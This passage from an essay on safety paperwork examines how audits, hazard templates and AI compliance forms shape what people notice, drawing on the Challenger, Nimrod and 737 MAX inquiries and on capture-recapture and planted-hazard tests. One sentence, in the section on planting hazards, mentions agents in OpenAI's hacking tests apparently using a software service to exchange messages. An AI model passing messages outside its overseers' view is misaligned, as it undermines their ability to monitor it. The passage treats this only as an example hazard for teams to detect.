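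Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, looked for evidence in 44 reports on major accidents. They collected the investigators' statements about what an audit could have done but did not do, and sorted them into nine kinds of failure in four groups:

- Auditors misjudged how important a threat was.
- Auditors did too little about known problems that were getting worse.
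- People were confused about an audit's purpose and scope.
- Auditors paid too little attention to critical hazards, for instance by concentrating on paperwork instead of operations, or missed threats while praising the company's performance.

The last group is the most relevant to templates, because an auditor who works through a set of documents has less time for the plant. But every case in the sample ended in a major accident, and the investigators knew the outcome. Auditors may concentrate on paperwork just as often at companies that have no accident, or may have prevented accidents that no report could then describe. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) acknowledges that critics made the same objection to his own book, saying he had chosen cases where the effect had already occurred.

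Corrective actions, the changes auditors tell a company to make, are a better source on this point because they record what auditors thought worth pursuing. Hutchinson examined 327 of them, according to the notes for *Do audits improve the safety of work*, an episode of a safety podcast. The resulting paper introduced the term "audit masquerade" and argued that audits can provide comfort instead of addressing serious safety problems. A researcher would also need to know which hazards were present but not mentioned to separate the form's influence from the auditors' own habits.

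Paperwork also tends to accumulate. Rae and colleagues (2018) used "safety clutter" to describe procedures, documents and roles kept in the name of safety that do nothing to make operational work safer. For *Decluttering Safety*, Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in Australian construction about it, including contractors, clients, regulators and trade unionists. An employers' representative said method statements had grown to between 60 and 90 pages. Companies knew nobody read them, so they added a short card on which workers had to assess the same hazards again.

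Another contractor's company had installed equipment that tracked its vehicles in real time, yet drivers still had to complete a form about each journey. A third contractor dealt with four or five external auditors a year, each with a different opinion of what the safety system should contain, and constantly revised it to satisfy them. This last account is the closest to what happened in the warehouse, where time moved from the work to the document. The revisions may well have been sincere, but it is harder to establish from an interview what they took time away from.

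These are opinions from people who may dislike paperwork for reasons other than safety. Lim and colleagues note that construction employs 9% of Australian workers but accounted for 23% of workplace deaths in 2023, despite its many safety procedures. That doesn't prove the procedures fail, since builders work at heights and around heavy machinery, and the share might be larger without the procedures. Lim and colleagues also caution that nobody has tested what happens when companies remove supposed clutter, and that some of it may protect people.

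### Hazards that an auditor can point to

Australia's National Occupational Health and Safety Commission concluded in 2001 that audit tools lead to a strong focus on tangible hazards, to the exclusion of latent, long-term health risks, Allford reports in *The process safety audit*. An auditor can spot a missing guard rail in seconds, but workers who will become ill from 20 years of breathing dust may look well on the day of the visit. Allford, of the European Process Safety Centre, sees a parallel with the slow-developing faults that lead to major accidents at chemical plants.

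"Tangible" does not mean quite the same as "component", though. A pipe that corrodes from the inside for ten years has a latent component fault that an auditor could easily miss. Two forklift routes that cross at a blind corner can produce an emergent failure, and anyone standing there can see the danger. The commission's criticism is therefore evidence of a bias towards hazards that are visible during an audit, which only partly overlaps with a bias towards parts. It was also a judgement about audit tools in general, not an experimental finding.

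Auditors might favour visible hazards even without a tool. The European Process Safety Centre surveyed its members and found that most respondents, all large multinational companies, let the audit team choose what to inspect. Allford describes two habits that can influence this choice. Auditors may concentrate on weaknesses they have already found at other sites, and they may notice what is loud, bright or easy to interpret while overlooking more informative clues. They also seldom see rare and dangerous operations, such as starting up a plant, during their visits.

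The auditor's beliefs about accidents also affect the result. Reiman and Rollenhagen (2011), in *Human and organizational biases affecting the management of safety*, argue that every approach to safety management rests on a theory of how accidents happen, which directs attention to some issues and away from others. They cite a comparison of accident investigators in several Swedish industries. Investigators in some industries, such as rail, tended to blame individual error, while others paid more attention to the conditions people worked in. If an auditor believes that accidents begin with careless workers, the entry under "organisational causes" may describe poor supervision of careless workers.

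A different form could still help such an auditor, but only to a limited extent. Most of the companies in the survey collected evidence from documents, observation and interviews, and staff can raise matters in an interview that nobody thought to put on a form. One company chose not to interview staff, for cultural reasons, so its auditors would have had fewer chances to hear about anything the documents left out.

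### New York's audits of hiring software

AI developers and their customers now undergo audits too. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer must have an independent auditor test such a tool for bias every year and publish a summary of the results.

The main calculation is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

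impact ratio = selection rate for a group / selection rate for the most often selected group.

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Auditors calculate this ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, but American employment lawyers have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

In a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and the legally required notices to job applicants from 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their software plays a big enough part in hiring to fall under the rules, so a missing audit might mean a violation, an exempt tool or no tool at all. Wright and colleagues call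 this "null compliance".

Almost all published audits had impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with lower ratios also had a reason to decide that the law did not apply to them.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported weak enforcement by the city department responsible for the law. The department relied on complaints and had received only two in about two years. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Both groups were applying the same law, so the difference probably came from how hard they looked or how they read the requirements. Similarly, the two hospital teams filled in the same FMEA worksheet and produced very different lists.

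Most of the employers had not published an audit form, so none of this shows that the form narrowed anyone's attention. The form is narrow, though. A tool that chose candidates by lottery would have impact ratios close to one but would be useless for finding people who could do the job. The required calculation also leaves out age and disability. An employer who took the audit seriously could see good ratios and stop worrying about a tool that rejects people with a speech impairment. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to study the employers who complied, and the sample included only 18.

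### Europe's summaries of training data

The European Union requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission supplies a template, so the summaries show how companies handle specific questions. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, searched for the summaries shortly after the Commission gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August 2026. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the group found 39 summaries and graded 38 of them. Most earned a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness. AIAL believes another 20 models should have had a summary but did not.

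The number of missing summaries depends partly on how one counts models. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. AIAL acknowledges that one summary might legally cover both if OpenAI built Sol from Luna without changing it much. Google issued single documents for whole families of models. AIAL found only one summary from a Chinese provider, MiniMax, although several other Chinese companies had recently released models.

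Some of the published summaries left out information that the template specifies. The template has a place for the internet domains from which a company collected data, but no provider named the specific websites. It also has a place for the names of crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, but Mistral and others left them out. A website's owner needs a crawler's name to block it. Many providers reported using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without stating which dated versions they had used, so readers cannot work out which pages went into the model.

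Other entries were too vague to check. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain step to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. AIAL concludes that most providers are trying to tick boxes instead of meeting their obligations. The grades are AIAL's own, and a company might have innocent reasons for a vague answer, such as poor records or a wish to protect trade secrets. Either way, the answer does not give readers the information the template was meant to supply.

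If AIAL is right about the law, the missing summaries are non-compliance and many of the vague ones are close to empty compliance. Both count somewhat against the idea that a form controls what the people filling it in notice. The companies' staff presumably noticed the question about domains but still gave no useful answer, so a more specific heading would not have helped unless someone insisted on a reply.

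The template did make the omissions easy to find. AIAL could point to Mistral's missing crawler names because there was a field for them.

### When compliance gives a hazard an owner

The theorists of decoupling do not dismiss paperwork. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organisations are less effective overall, and they point out that people who publicly commit themselves to a procedure may also work hard behind the scenes for good results. Power argues in a 2019 article that audit trails can make a value visible and give it practical force that it would otherwise lack. One example is the cost of caring for a patient, which was only an economist's idea until hospital accountants began to measure it. Similarly, false stock labels might remain a rumour in the warehouse until someone has to count them every week.

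A formal record can also protect the person who raises a problem, because a manager has to respond to "three false labels" in a log that an inspector will read. Hospital audits can do this by giving staff figures to use when they raise problems with their leaders, and by making it more acceptable to comment on a colleague's work.

Some of the best evidence on formal compliance comes from the field that Edelman studied, in a 2006 analysis by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly of 708 private American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. Diversity training and diversity evaluations did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. The broadest gains followed when employers made particular people responsible for the result, such as a committee or a full-time member of staff. Training and evaluations also worked better where employers had done this. *Structure, Agency,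 and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's later book, asks when symbolic structures might be effective, and the 2006 study suggests that one condition is having particular people responsible for the result.

That result is relevant to the last step of the warehouse story, in which the new label lost its owner. The regulator could keep the log but make the supervisor responsible for all false stock records and allow enough hours to look for them. The 20 labels would then be the minimum the supervisor had to check. However, making someone responsible may work less well for safety, because a hazard nobody has thought of is much harder to count than diversity in management.

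Audits can build expertise too. More than half of the companies in the European Process Safety Centre's survey used auditors from their other sites. These auditors often know where to look for trouble, and they bring good ideas back to their own sites, though they may miss the same problems as the colleagues they audit. Allford also reports that managers who have just taken over a plant increasingly ask for an audit. They may want a baseline that makes their later performance look good, but they evidently expect the auditors to find problems.

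Inspections can also reduce injuries. In 2012 David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 workplaces in California that safety inspectors had chosen at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The random choice makes this much stronger evidence than a collection of accident reports. But these inspectors visited the workplaces, whereas Provan and Rae's complaint is about regulators who check documents because they cannot see the work. For an AI company, the equivalent of a site visit would be to give inspectors access to the models and to records of what the models did, as METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's reports.

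## Accidents that happened with the paperwork complete

A hazard can get past a completed safety analysis because the template had no place for it, because engineers recorded it but misjudged it, or because they recorded it correctly and managers accepted it anyway. Adding a heading to the template helps only in the first case. Preventing misjudgement requires better evidence or better judges, and preventing managers from accepting a known hazard requires someone with the authority and the will to refuse.

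Official inquiries into the losses of the space shuttle Challenger, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners give enough detail to tell these apart. In each case, somebody had written down at least part of the hazard before anyone died.

### Challenger and the Critical Items List

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings, and the secondary ring was supposed to hold if the primary one failed.

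NASA used FMEA to find parts whose failure could be fatal, then entered them on a Critical Items List. "Criticality 1R" meant that a part had a backup, and "Criticality 1" meant that it had none. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces how the entry for the booster joint changed. In 1980 NASA rated the joint 1R, although the text of the entry gave reason to doubt the backup, a secondary ring. Once pressure in the booster passed about 40% of its expected maximum, the joint's metal parts bent away from each other and the secondary ring could lose its seal, and nobody knew whether it would seal again.

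In December 1982 NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center changed the rating to 1. The new entry listed leakage at the joints as the failure mode. Gas would burn through the metal and probably burst the casing, causing the loss of the vehicle and crew. This description closely matched what happened three years later.

Shuttle rules required such a system to survive a single failure, so NASA needed a waiver to keep using the joint. An official at headquarters approved one on 28 March 1983, a week before the next flight. Two other NASA managers told the commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the official denied this.

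The list also required a "rationale for retention", a short argument for continuing to fly with the part. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), written by a committee of outside engineers, compared the joint's rationale with what NASA knew at the time. The rationale cited 18 motors without a failure and 1,076 successful joints on an older rocket, the Titan III. It left out important differences between the two designs, heat damage to O-rings on the Titan and on the second shuttle flight, and a failure during a pressure test. The committee thought these rationales generally leaned towards proving a design safe. Confirmation bias would produce the same pattern, especially under a heading that calls only for reasons to keep a part.

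### What the joint's entry left out

Nobody updated the rationale after 1982, even as evidence of problems with the joints grew. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to check for leaks. The air could blow holes in the putty that protected the rings, and at ignition the holes directed jets of hot gas onto the rubber. As NASA raised the pressure of this check on the nozzle joints from 50 pounds per square inch to 100 and then to 200, the share of flights with problems at those joints rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%.

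The leak check worked as its designers intended, and the rationale counted it in the design's favour, but it also damaged the protection around the seal. An FMEA row for "O-ring leaks" gives an analyst little reason to consider whether the test for leaks could cause one. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, nevertheless worked out the connection by April 1984. Thiokol and NASA kept the higher pressure because a lower-pressure test could miss a bad seal hidden behind the putty.

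The other missing subject was cold. In 1985 Thiokol tested how well a compressed O-ring followed the metal as the gap opened. At 100°F it stayed in contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. The commission lists a joint temperature of 31°F for Challenger's launch. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, and the company's managers overruled them after NASA objected.

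### Why NASA kept flying

Many managers did not believe their own list. Glynn Lunney, who had helped approve the waiver, told the Rogers Commission that he expected the backup to work except when the dimensions of the parts added up badly. Neither the list nor the waiver included this qualification. Although the list classified the joint correctly, the problem reports people used every day kept describing it as 1R. The commission found that one tracking system still did so on 7 March 1986, more than five weeks after the accident.

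The number of entries may have weakened the warning too. According to the National Research Council, the shuttle had 2,369 items in the two most serious categories, and 56 Criticality 1 failures had already happened on the orbiter in flight without the predicted disaster. A manager who knew this could fairly easily stop treating "Criticality 1" as an alarm. After the accident, NASA tightened its rules for the analysis, and the estimated number of items rose to 4,686. At half an hour each, reading them would take 2,343 hours, more than a year of full-time work. A more thorough template can make it harder to see which entry matters, and the Council's committee urged NASA to rank the items by how likely they were to cause harm.

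In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes a "normalisation of deviance", in which engineers found unexpected damage, explained it, and treated it as acceptable from then on. They mostly followed the rules as they did so, since a waiver was an ordinary step in the process. Vaughan rejects the idea that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of an O-ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. NASA accepted further flights on that 0.005-inch margin. In April 1985 a primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, imposed a formal launch constraint in response, then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

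A different template would probably not have prevented the Challenger accident, because NASA already had one besides FMEA. Its hazard analysis was supposed to cover threats that FMEA leaves out, such as the environment and how crews interact with machines. But the committee found that in practice the hazard analysis was a "dead-end box", which took in information but had no effect on waivers. Staff often copied the retention rationale into it.

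A required heading for contrary evidence might still have helped people further from the work. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told the commission that he would have insisted on a redesign if he had learned in 1982 that the backup seal was unreliable, though that is easier to say after the accident. In August 1985 Thiokol's briefing at NASA headquarters called the lack of a good secondary seal "most critical" but also concluded that it was safe to continue flying.

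Money, schedule and authority explain more of the Challenger accident than the paperwork does. Under those pressures, engineers could complete a better form and still be overruled. Evaluators had ranked Thiokol last of four bidders on design and development, but NASA chose it largely because it was cheapest. The flight rate rose while Marshall's safety staff shrank. At headquarters, one member of the chief engineer's staff spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. Some safety offices reported to the managers whose work they were meant to check, and nobody invited a safety representative to the discussion the night before the launch.

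### The Nimrod that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate, and published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009.

Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, got into a compartment near a fuel tank and ignited on a duct that carried hot air. A leaking fuel coupling was the next most likely source. An overflow could have caused the fire without any part failing. The manufacturers had fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Each addition worked as intended, but together they put fuel next to a source of ignition.

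Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems and a project team at the Ministry of Defence had produced a safety case for the Nimrod, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the review's figures for the exercise, nearly four years and more than £400,000. The safety case did have an entry for fire caused by the duct, numbered H73. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, which uses the Nimrod as a warning to later authors, compares several of its statements with the facts:

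| What the authors of the safety case wrote | What was true |
|---|---|
| A system would detect and put out a fire in the compartment | The compartment had no such system |
| Crews used the duct only to start the engines | Crews routinely used it throughout a flight, for extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the outside of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing in others |
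| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and once a fortnight by 2006 |

All four errors made the aircraft look safer. A pilot or a mechanic could have corrected them in an afternoon, but operators at the Nimrod's base did not know the safety case existed. Its full text was accessible from only one computer, at a BAE Systems site.

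BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company's staff gave the impression that they had finished the work. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully and later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports. Army Technology reported that at the inquest George Baber, who led the ministry's team, acknowledged mistakes in a hazard assessment that could have identified the fault.

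Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He mainly blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved thought they were documenting something they already knew. That record was evidence of safety, but less of it applied to XV230 than they supposed, because the aircraft had carried its permanent refuelling equipment for about half that time and was flying more demanding missions as it aged. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct of the same kind ruptured on another Nimrod.

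### Whether another form would have saved the Nimrod

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", bringing the work in-house and making the documents more focused. The new name is meant to offset the bias created by a top-level claim that the aircraft is safe, and it might have made the team less willing to start from the assumption that it was "safe anyway". But H73 was already marked "Open", which is about as clear a warning as a form can give, and the people responsible for it either did not see the warning or did not act on it. A rule against approving a safety case with open hazards would also have had little effect, since the team could have closed H73 by calling it tolerable.

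The overflow is a better example of a hazard that an extra prompt might have caught. The safety case did not identify the danger that a valve just in front of the compartment could release fuel during refuelling. Crews had already seen fuel escape from this valve, run back along the outside of the aircraft and re-enter through joints and seals. An instruction to check each compartment against leaks reported nearby might have led engineers to connect those incidents with the duct. But somebody would still have had to look up the incidents, and the people preparing the safety case had not checked even the leak rate of the couplings.

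Most of the evidence therefore points to misjudgement, and to something close to decoupling, in which the document has little to do with the aircraft. The engineers had a line for the duct and left it unfinished, so the evidence does not show that the form directed conscientious engineers' attention away from the duct.

Haddon-Cave found that financial pressure and reorganisation contributed heavily to the loss. After a 1998 defence review, the ministry set its logistics organisation a target of 20% cost cuts in five years, and repeated restructuring distracted staff from airworthiness. The project team delegated the safety case to a fairly junior person without enough supervision. XV230 would probably have left service before 2006 if the Nimrod's replacement had not been so late. These pressures help explain why so many people signed a document they had not checked. Haddon-Cave also held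 ten named individuals responsible, however, and believed that careful work on the safety case would have prevented the accident.

### The 737 MAX and the missing alarms

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high. Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, responded by moving part of the tail to push the nose down. When the pilots countered this, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The sensor's error was a component fault, but the software worked as Boeing had specified.

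Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. It used a functional hazard assessment, a template in which engineers list an aircraft's functions, the ways each could go wrong and the severity of the effects. Under American guidance, the severity rating then determines how rare the failure must be:

| Rating | How rare the failure must be |
|---|---|
| Major | No more than about once in 100,000 flight hours |
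| Hazardous | No more than about once in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | No more than about once in a billion flight hours, and never from a single fault |

Boeing rated unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". That rating made it acceptable on paper for MCAS to rely on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled this out.

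The rating depended on Boeing's assumption, which the guidance allowed, that pilots would recognise the problem and begin to correct it within about four seconds. To check the severity, Boeing put pilots in a simulator and moved the tail as MCAS would have moved it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined these tests for its September 2019 recommendations. Boeing had not simulated the sensor failure that would set MCAS off, so its pilots dealt only with the tail movement. The same bad sensor reading that set off MCAS also gave the crews of the two airliners a violently shaking control column, which warns of a stall, and alerts that their instruments disagreed about speed and altitude.

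Here a format plausibly did steer attention away from an emergent failure. In a functional assessment, engineers take one function at a time and judge how bad its failure would be, whatever the cause. This sensibly makes a large job manageable, but it separates a failure from the other effects of its cause. The stall warning and the instrument alerts belonged to other functions. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider the combined effect of all the alerts when they assume that pilots will respond correctly.

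MCAS also changed during development. At first it could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, and only when a second measurement, of the forces on the aircraft, also indicated an extreme manoeuvre. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and stopped requiring the second measurement, but the rating stayed the same.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators that reported in October 2019, found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the documents it gave the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Different groups at the agency received information about it in fragments. A reviewer could have found each document in order without learning how the software had changed.

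A different template seems more likely to have helped here than in the other two cases. STPA would have made analysts consider when a nose-down command is dangerous and what the pilots would believe then. Even a new field for "other alerts from the same cause" could have led analysts to include the shaking control column in simulator tests, where slow pilot responses might have forced Boeing to change the rating.

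Some Boeing staff had noticed the danger without such a column, however. The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation and found the result catastrophic. In 2015 an employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing did not give the FAA the 2012 result, and it kept the design.

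The committee's explanation is mostly about money and authority. Boeing was racing to compete with a new Airbus model and wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed the training. In 2013, Boeing staff agreed not to present MCAS to outsiders as a new function, because doing so could lead to more certification work and training. The FAA had also delegated many of its checks to Boeing employees. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

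These motives would have affected how engineers filled in any form. But an engineer who must list every alert that accompanies a failure will probably do so, because the answer is factual and a colleague can check it. It is much easier to be too optimistic about how quickly a pilot will react. A better template could therefore have made wishful answers harder to give at Boeing, though the motives would have remained.

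### The hazards that leave no inquiry

Like the 44 accident reports that Hutchinson and colleagues used to study audits, these inquiries leave out every case in which the paperwork worked.

Suppose two airlines' fleets each have 1,000 hazards. Engineers who use a template fix 950 of them in one fleet, while engineers without a template fix 800 in the other. If one in ten of the remaining hazards causes an accident, the fleets have five accidents and 20. Investigators who study the five will find a completed template every time, with the fatal hazard missing, misjudged or excused. They could write five accurate reports on the template's failures, although it had prevented 15 accidents. (The numbers are invented.)

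Hindsight makes these entries look more conspicuous than they were. After XV230 burned, H73 was the most important line in its safety case, but the people who skimmed the document before the fire saw it among many other open hazards. The booster joint was also on a list with more than 2,000 other items. This excuses NASA's managers less than it might seem, because they also knew that O-rings had been damaged on flight after flight, and most of the other items had no such record.

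One partial remedy is to inspect the paperwork on parts that have not failed. The National Research Council's committee did this by auditing other entries on the shuttle's list. It found that many retention rationales only described the hardware's specifications, design and testing, and that some emphasised favourable evidence and neglected the rest. The joint's entry was therefore not a rare lapse. But the committee existed only because of Challenger, and its members knew what kind of fault to look for.

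The same audit gives a rough count of where safety improvements came from. Before the shuttle could fly again, NASA required 23 changes to the main engines and 48 to the orbiter. Only five of these 71 changes had the FMEA, the Critical Items List or a hazard analysis listed as their original source. Across the whole shuttle, most of the required changes addressed concerns engineers already had from flights and other engineering work. This is partly because NASA chose many of the changes before it finished redoing its FMEAs. The new FMEAs did reveal failure modes that earlier versions had missed.

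NASA's staff defended the result of five out of 71, which looks like a poor return on an enormous amount of paperwork. They told the committee that FMEA is mainly a tool for the early stages of design, so finding few new critical items years later confirmed that the original design was strong. The committee accepted this explanation, but the count cannot test it because it leaves out any hazard that engineers removed in the 1970s after filling in an FMEA row.

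## How to test a template for blind spots and reduce them

A company can look for a template's blind spots before an accident, rather than learn of them from the inquiry afterward. It can compare the hazard lists of teams that analyzed the same system separately, or hide known hazards in a system description and check which ones a team finds.

### Estimating what two teams both missed

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. This method, capture-recapture, also works on lists of hazards. If one team lists *n*₁ hazards, another lists *n*₂, and *m* appear on both lists, then

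estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

The two hospital teams that analysed antibiotics each listed 50 failures, and 17 were on both lists. The second team therefore found 17 of the first team's 50, or 34%. If it also found 34% of all possible failures, the total would be 50/0.34, or about 147. Together the teams listed 83, about 56% of that total, which would leave about 64 failures that neither team found.

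In a rough check against the hospitals' incident reports, 13 of 22 incidents (59%) were of types that the teams had listed. This is close to 56% partly by luck, because seven of the other nine incidents were of a single type, omitted doses.

The formula assumes that the teams work independently, that both face the same set of hazards, and that every hazard is equally easy to find. A template can easily break the last assumption. Suppose a system has 100 component faults and 100 emergent failures, and a worksheet leads each team to find a random half of the faults and none of the emergent failures. Each team lists 50 hazards, and about 25 appear on both lists. The formula then estimates 50 × 50/25 = 100 hazards, which matches the number of component faults but is only half the true total of 200.

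Other errors raise the estimate. If some failures could happen in only one of the hospitals, the lists would overlap less and the total would look larger. The total also depends on how strictly the researcher matches failures. More lenient matching that paired 25 failures instead of 17 would give a total of 100, implying that the teams had found 75% of them. Two teams using different methods may also overlap less because each method directs them to different hazards, so comparing an FMEA with an STPA could give too high a figure. For the hospitals, 147 is probably too low, since it leaves out whatever the shared worksheet caused both teams to miss.

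Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the early 1990s to decide whether to inspect a document again. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2001), Briand, El-Emam and colleagues tested several versions of the method on requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects, which professionals at NASA had inspected separately. The versions tended to underestimate the number of defects, and none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. The researchers recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. It uses the number of inspectors who found each defect, so it needs lists from more than two inspectors to work well.

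Results also vary with the documents. In a study of requirements that students wrote for a university course, *Evaluation of capture-recapture models* reports estimates that were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but still useful for deciding whether to inspect again. Hazard estimates seem best used the same way. The estimate of 147 is a good reason to keep looking after finding 83 hazards, though it shouldn't be treated as a count.

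A company could also make a separate estimate for each kind of hazard, but the counts soon become too small for the estimates to be reliable. If two teams each list four emergent failures and two appear on both lists, the estimated total is eight. If only one appears on both lists, the estimate is 16, and if none do, there is no estimate because the formula divides by zero.

Inspectors may be better at judging how much they have found than the fault-tree experiments suggest. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors estimated what share of the defects they had found, and the median error was zero. However, individual estimates could still have been far too high or too low, and the inspectors were looking for mistakes in a document rather than imagining how a system might fail.

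### Planting hazards and randomising the form

Planted hazards can expose a blind spot that two teams share, because the researcher already knows which hazards are there. Harlan Mills proposed something similar for software in 1972. If testers find eight of ten planted defects and 40 real ones, they have probably found about 80% of the real defects, for an estimated total of 50. John Musa and colleagues later objected that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones.

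Two of the NASA documents largely avoided this problem because the researchers had put back real defects that engineers had discovered only in later stages of development. A company could do the same with hazards by describing a system as it stood before an incident. For OpenAI's hacking tests, the description would mention that agents could store text on the service that supplied their software. A team would pass if it wrote down that agents might use the service to exchange messages. A company's own unpublished near misses would work better than famous incidents, which engineers have read about and which appear in language models' training data.

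A test for blind spots should compare how often teams using different forms find the same hazard. If a team with an FMEA worksheet finds eight planted component faults but only two planted emergent failures, the component faults may have been easier to find. If teams with a blank page find five of the same emergent failures, the worksheet may have caused the first team to miss some.

Such an experiment needs many participants. If blank-page teams found a certain emergent failure 50% of the time and FMEA teams found it 30% of the time, a researcher would need about 93 teams of each kind, by the standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Stuttgart experiment had three groups per method. Planting several hazards of each kind and testing individuals instead of teams would greatly reduce the number of participants needed.

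Researchers have done parts of this kind of test. Karen Boyd planted ethical problems in a dataset, but the engineers who received a datasheet also received extra facts. The American power industry ran a trial without telling its analysts about a real accident, but compared methods only with one another.

A more recent study did include a blank page. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops in which 54 people listed the benefits and risks of an AI system and ways to reduce the risks. Some groups considered a chatbot companion and others a system that allocates kidneys for transplant. Two of the groups working on the chatbot had an empty canvas. The others used one of two structured methods:

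- In a Futures Wheel, people write down what would happen if the system became common, then what would follow from that, in three rings.
- In an empathy map, they choose a person whom the system affects and record what that person would see, hear, say, do, think and feel.

The structured methods did clearly better, so the researchers dropped the empty canvas from the second half of the study. This counts against the claim that using a template is always worse than using none. But unlike FMEA, neither method divides a system into parts, so the result is only weak evidence about FMEA. The researchers also measured performance by ratings of qualities such as plausibility and severity, and a rater might mark down a strange but real hazard as implausible. Each of the ten workshops apparently had one group and a different combination of topic, method and AI assistance, so an unusually good or bad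 group could have affected the comparison.

In *Privy*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 24 people who work on AI products to use either a privacy worksheet or a version of it in which a language model offered suggestions. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the results without knowing which version had produced them. On a six-point scale, risks from the language-model version averaged 5.09 for relevance and 5.46 for severity, compared with 4.06 and 4.49 for the plain worksheet.

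Every participant in the study had to choose three risks from the same list of 12 types, so the study couldn't show whether the list was missing any. The ratings do suggest overconfidence. Participants considered their own remedies effective for 56 of the 72 risks (78%), while the experts' average effectiveness rating was 3.86, just below "slightly agree". The structured form may not have caused this, since there was no group without one for comparison.

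### Listing hazards before opening the form

The easiest promising remedy is to have each team member list hazards before seeing the template. Managers in the 1988 fault-tree experiment were better at judging missing causes after they had thought of some themselves, and the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case recovered four lost doubts from their first-reading notes. *RiskLens* (2026) presents a tool that shows AI developers past incidents. In its user study, 21 participants similarly drew their own picture of a product's risks before they saw the tool's recommendations, so the researchers could see each person's starting point.

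People should make these lists alone. In a group, they have to wait their turn to speak and may worry about being judged, both of which Govers and colleagues cite as known weaknesses of open brainstorming. Five people working for half an hour each would spend two and a half hours in total and produce five independent lists, which meets the minimum of four inspectors for a capture-recapture estimate.

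This remedy has limits. An engineer who has filled in FMEA worksheets for 20 years may list parts out of habit, even without the form. If an auditor starts asking for the individual lists, a busy team can copy them from the finished worksheet. The lists would then overlap almost completely, and the capture-recapture estimate would wrongly indicate that hardly anything was missing.

### A field for what the form leaves out

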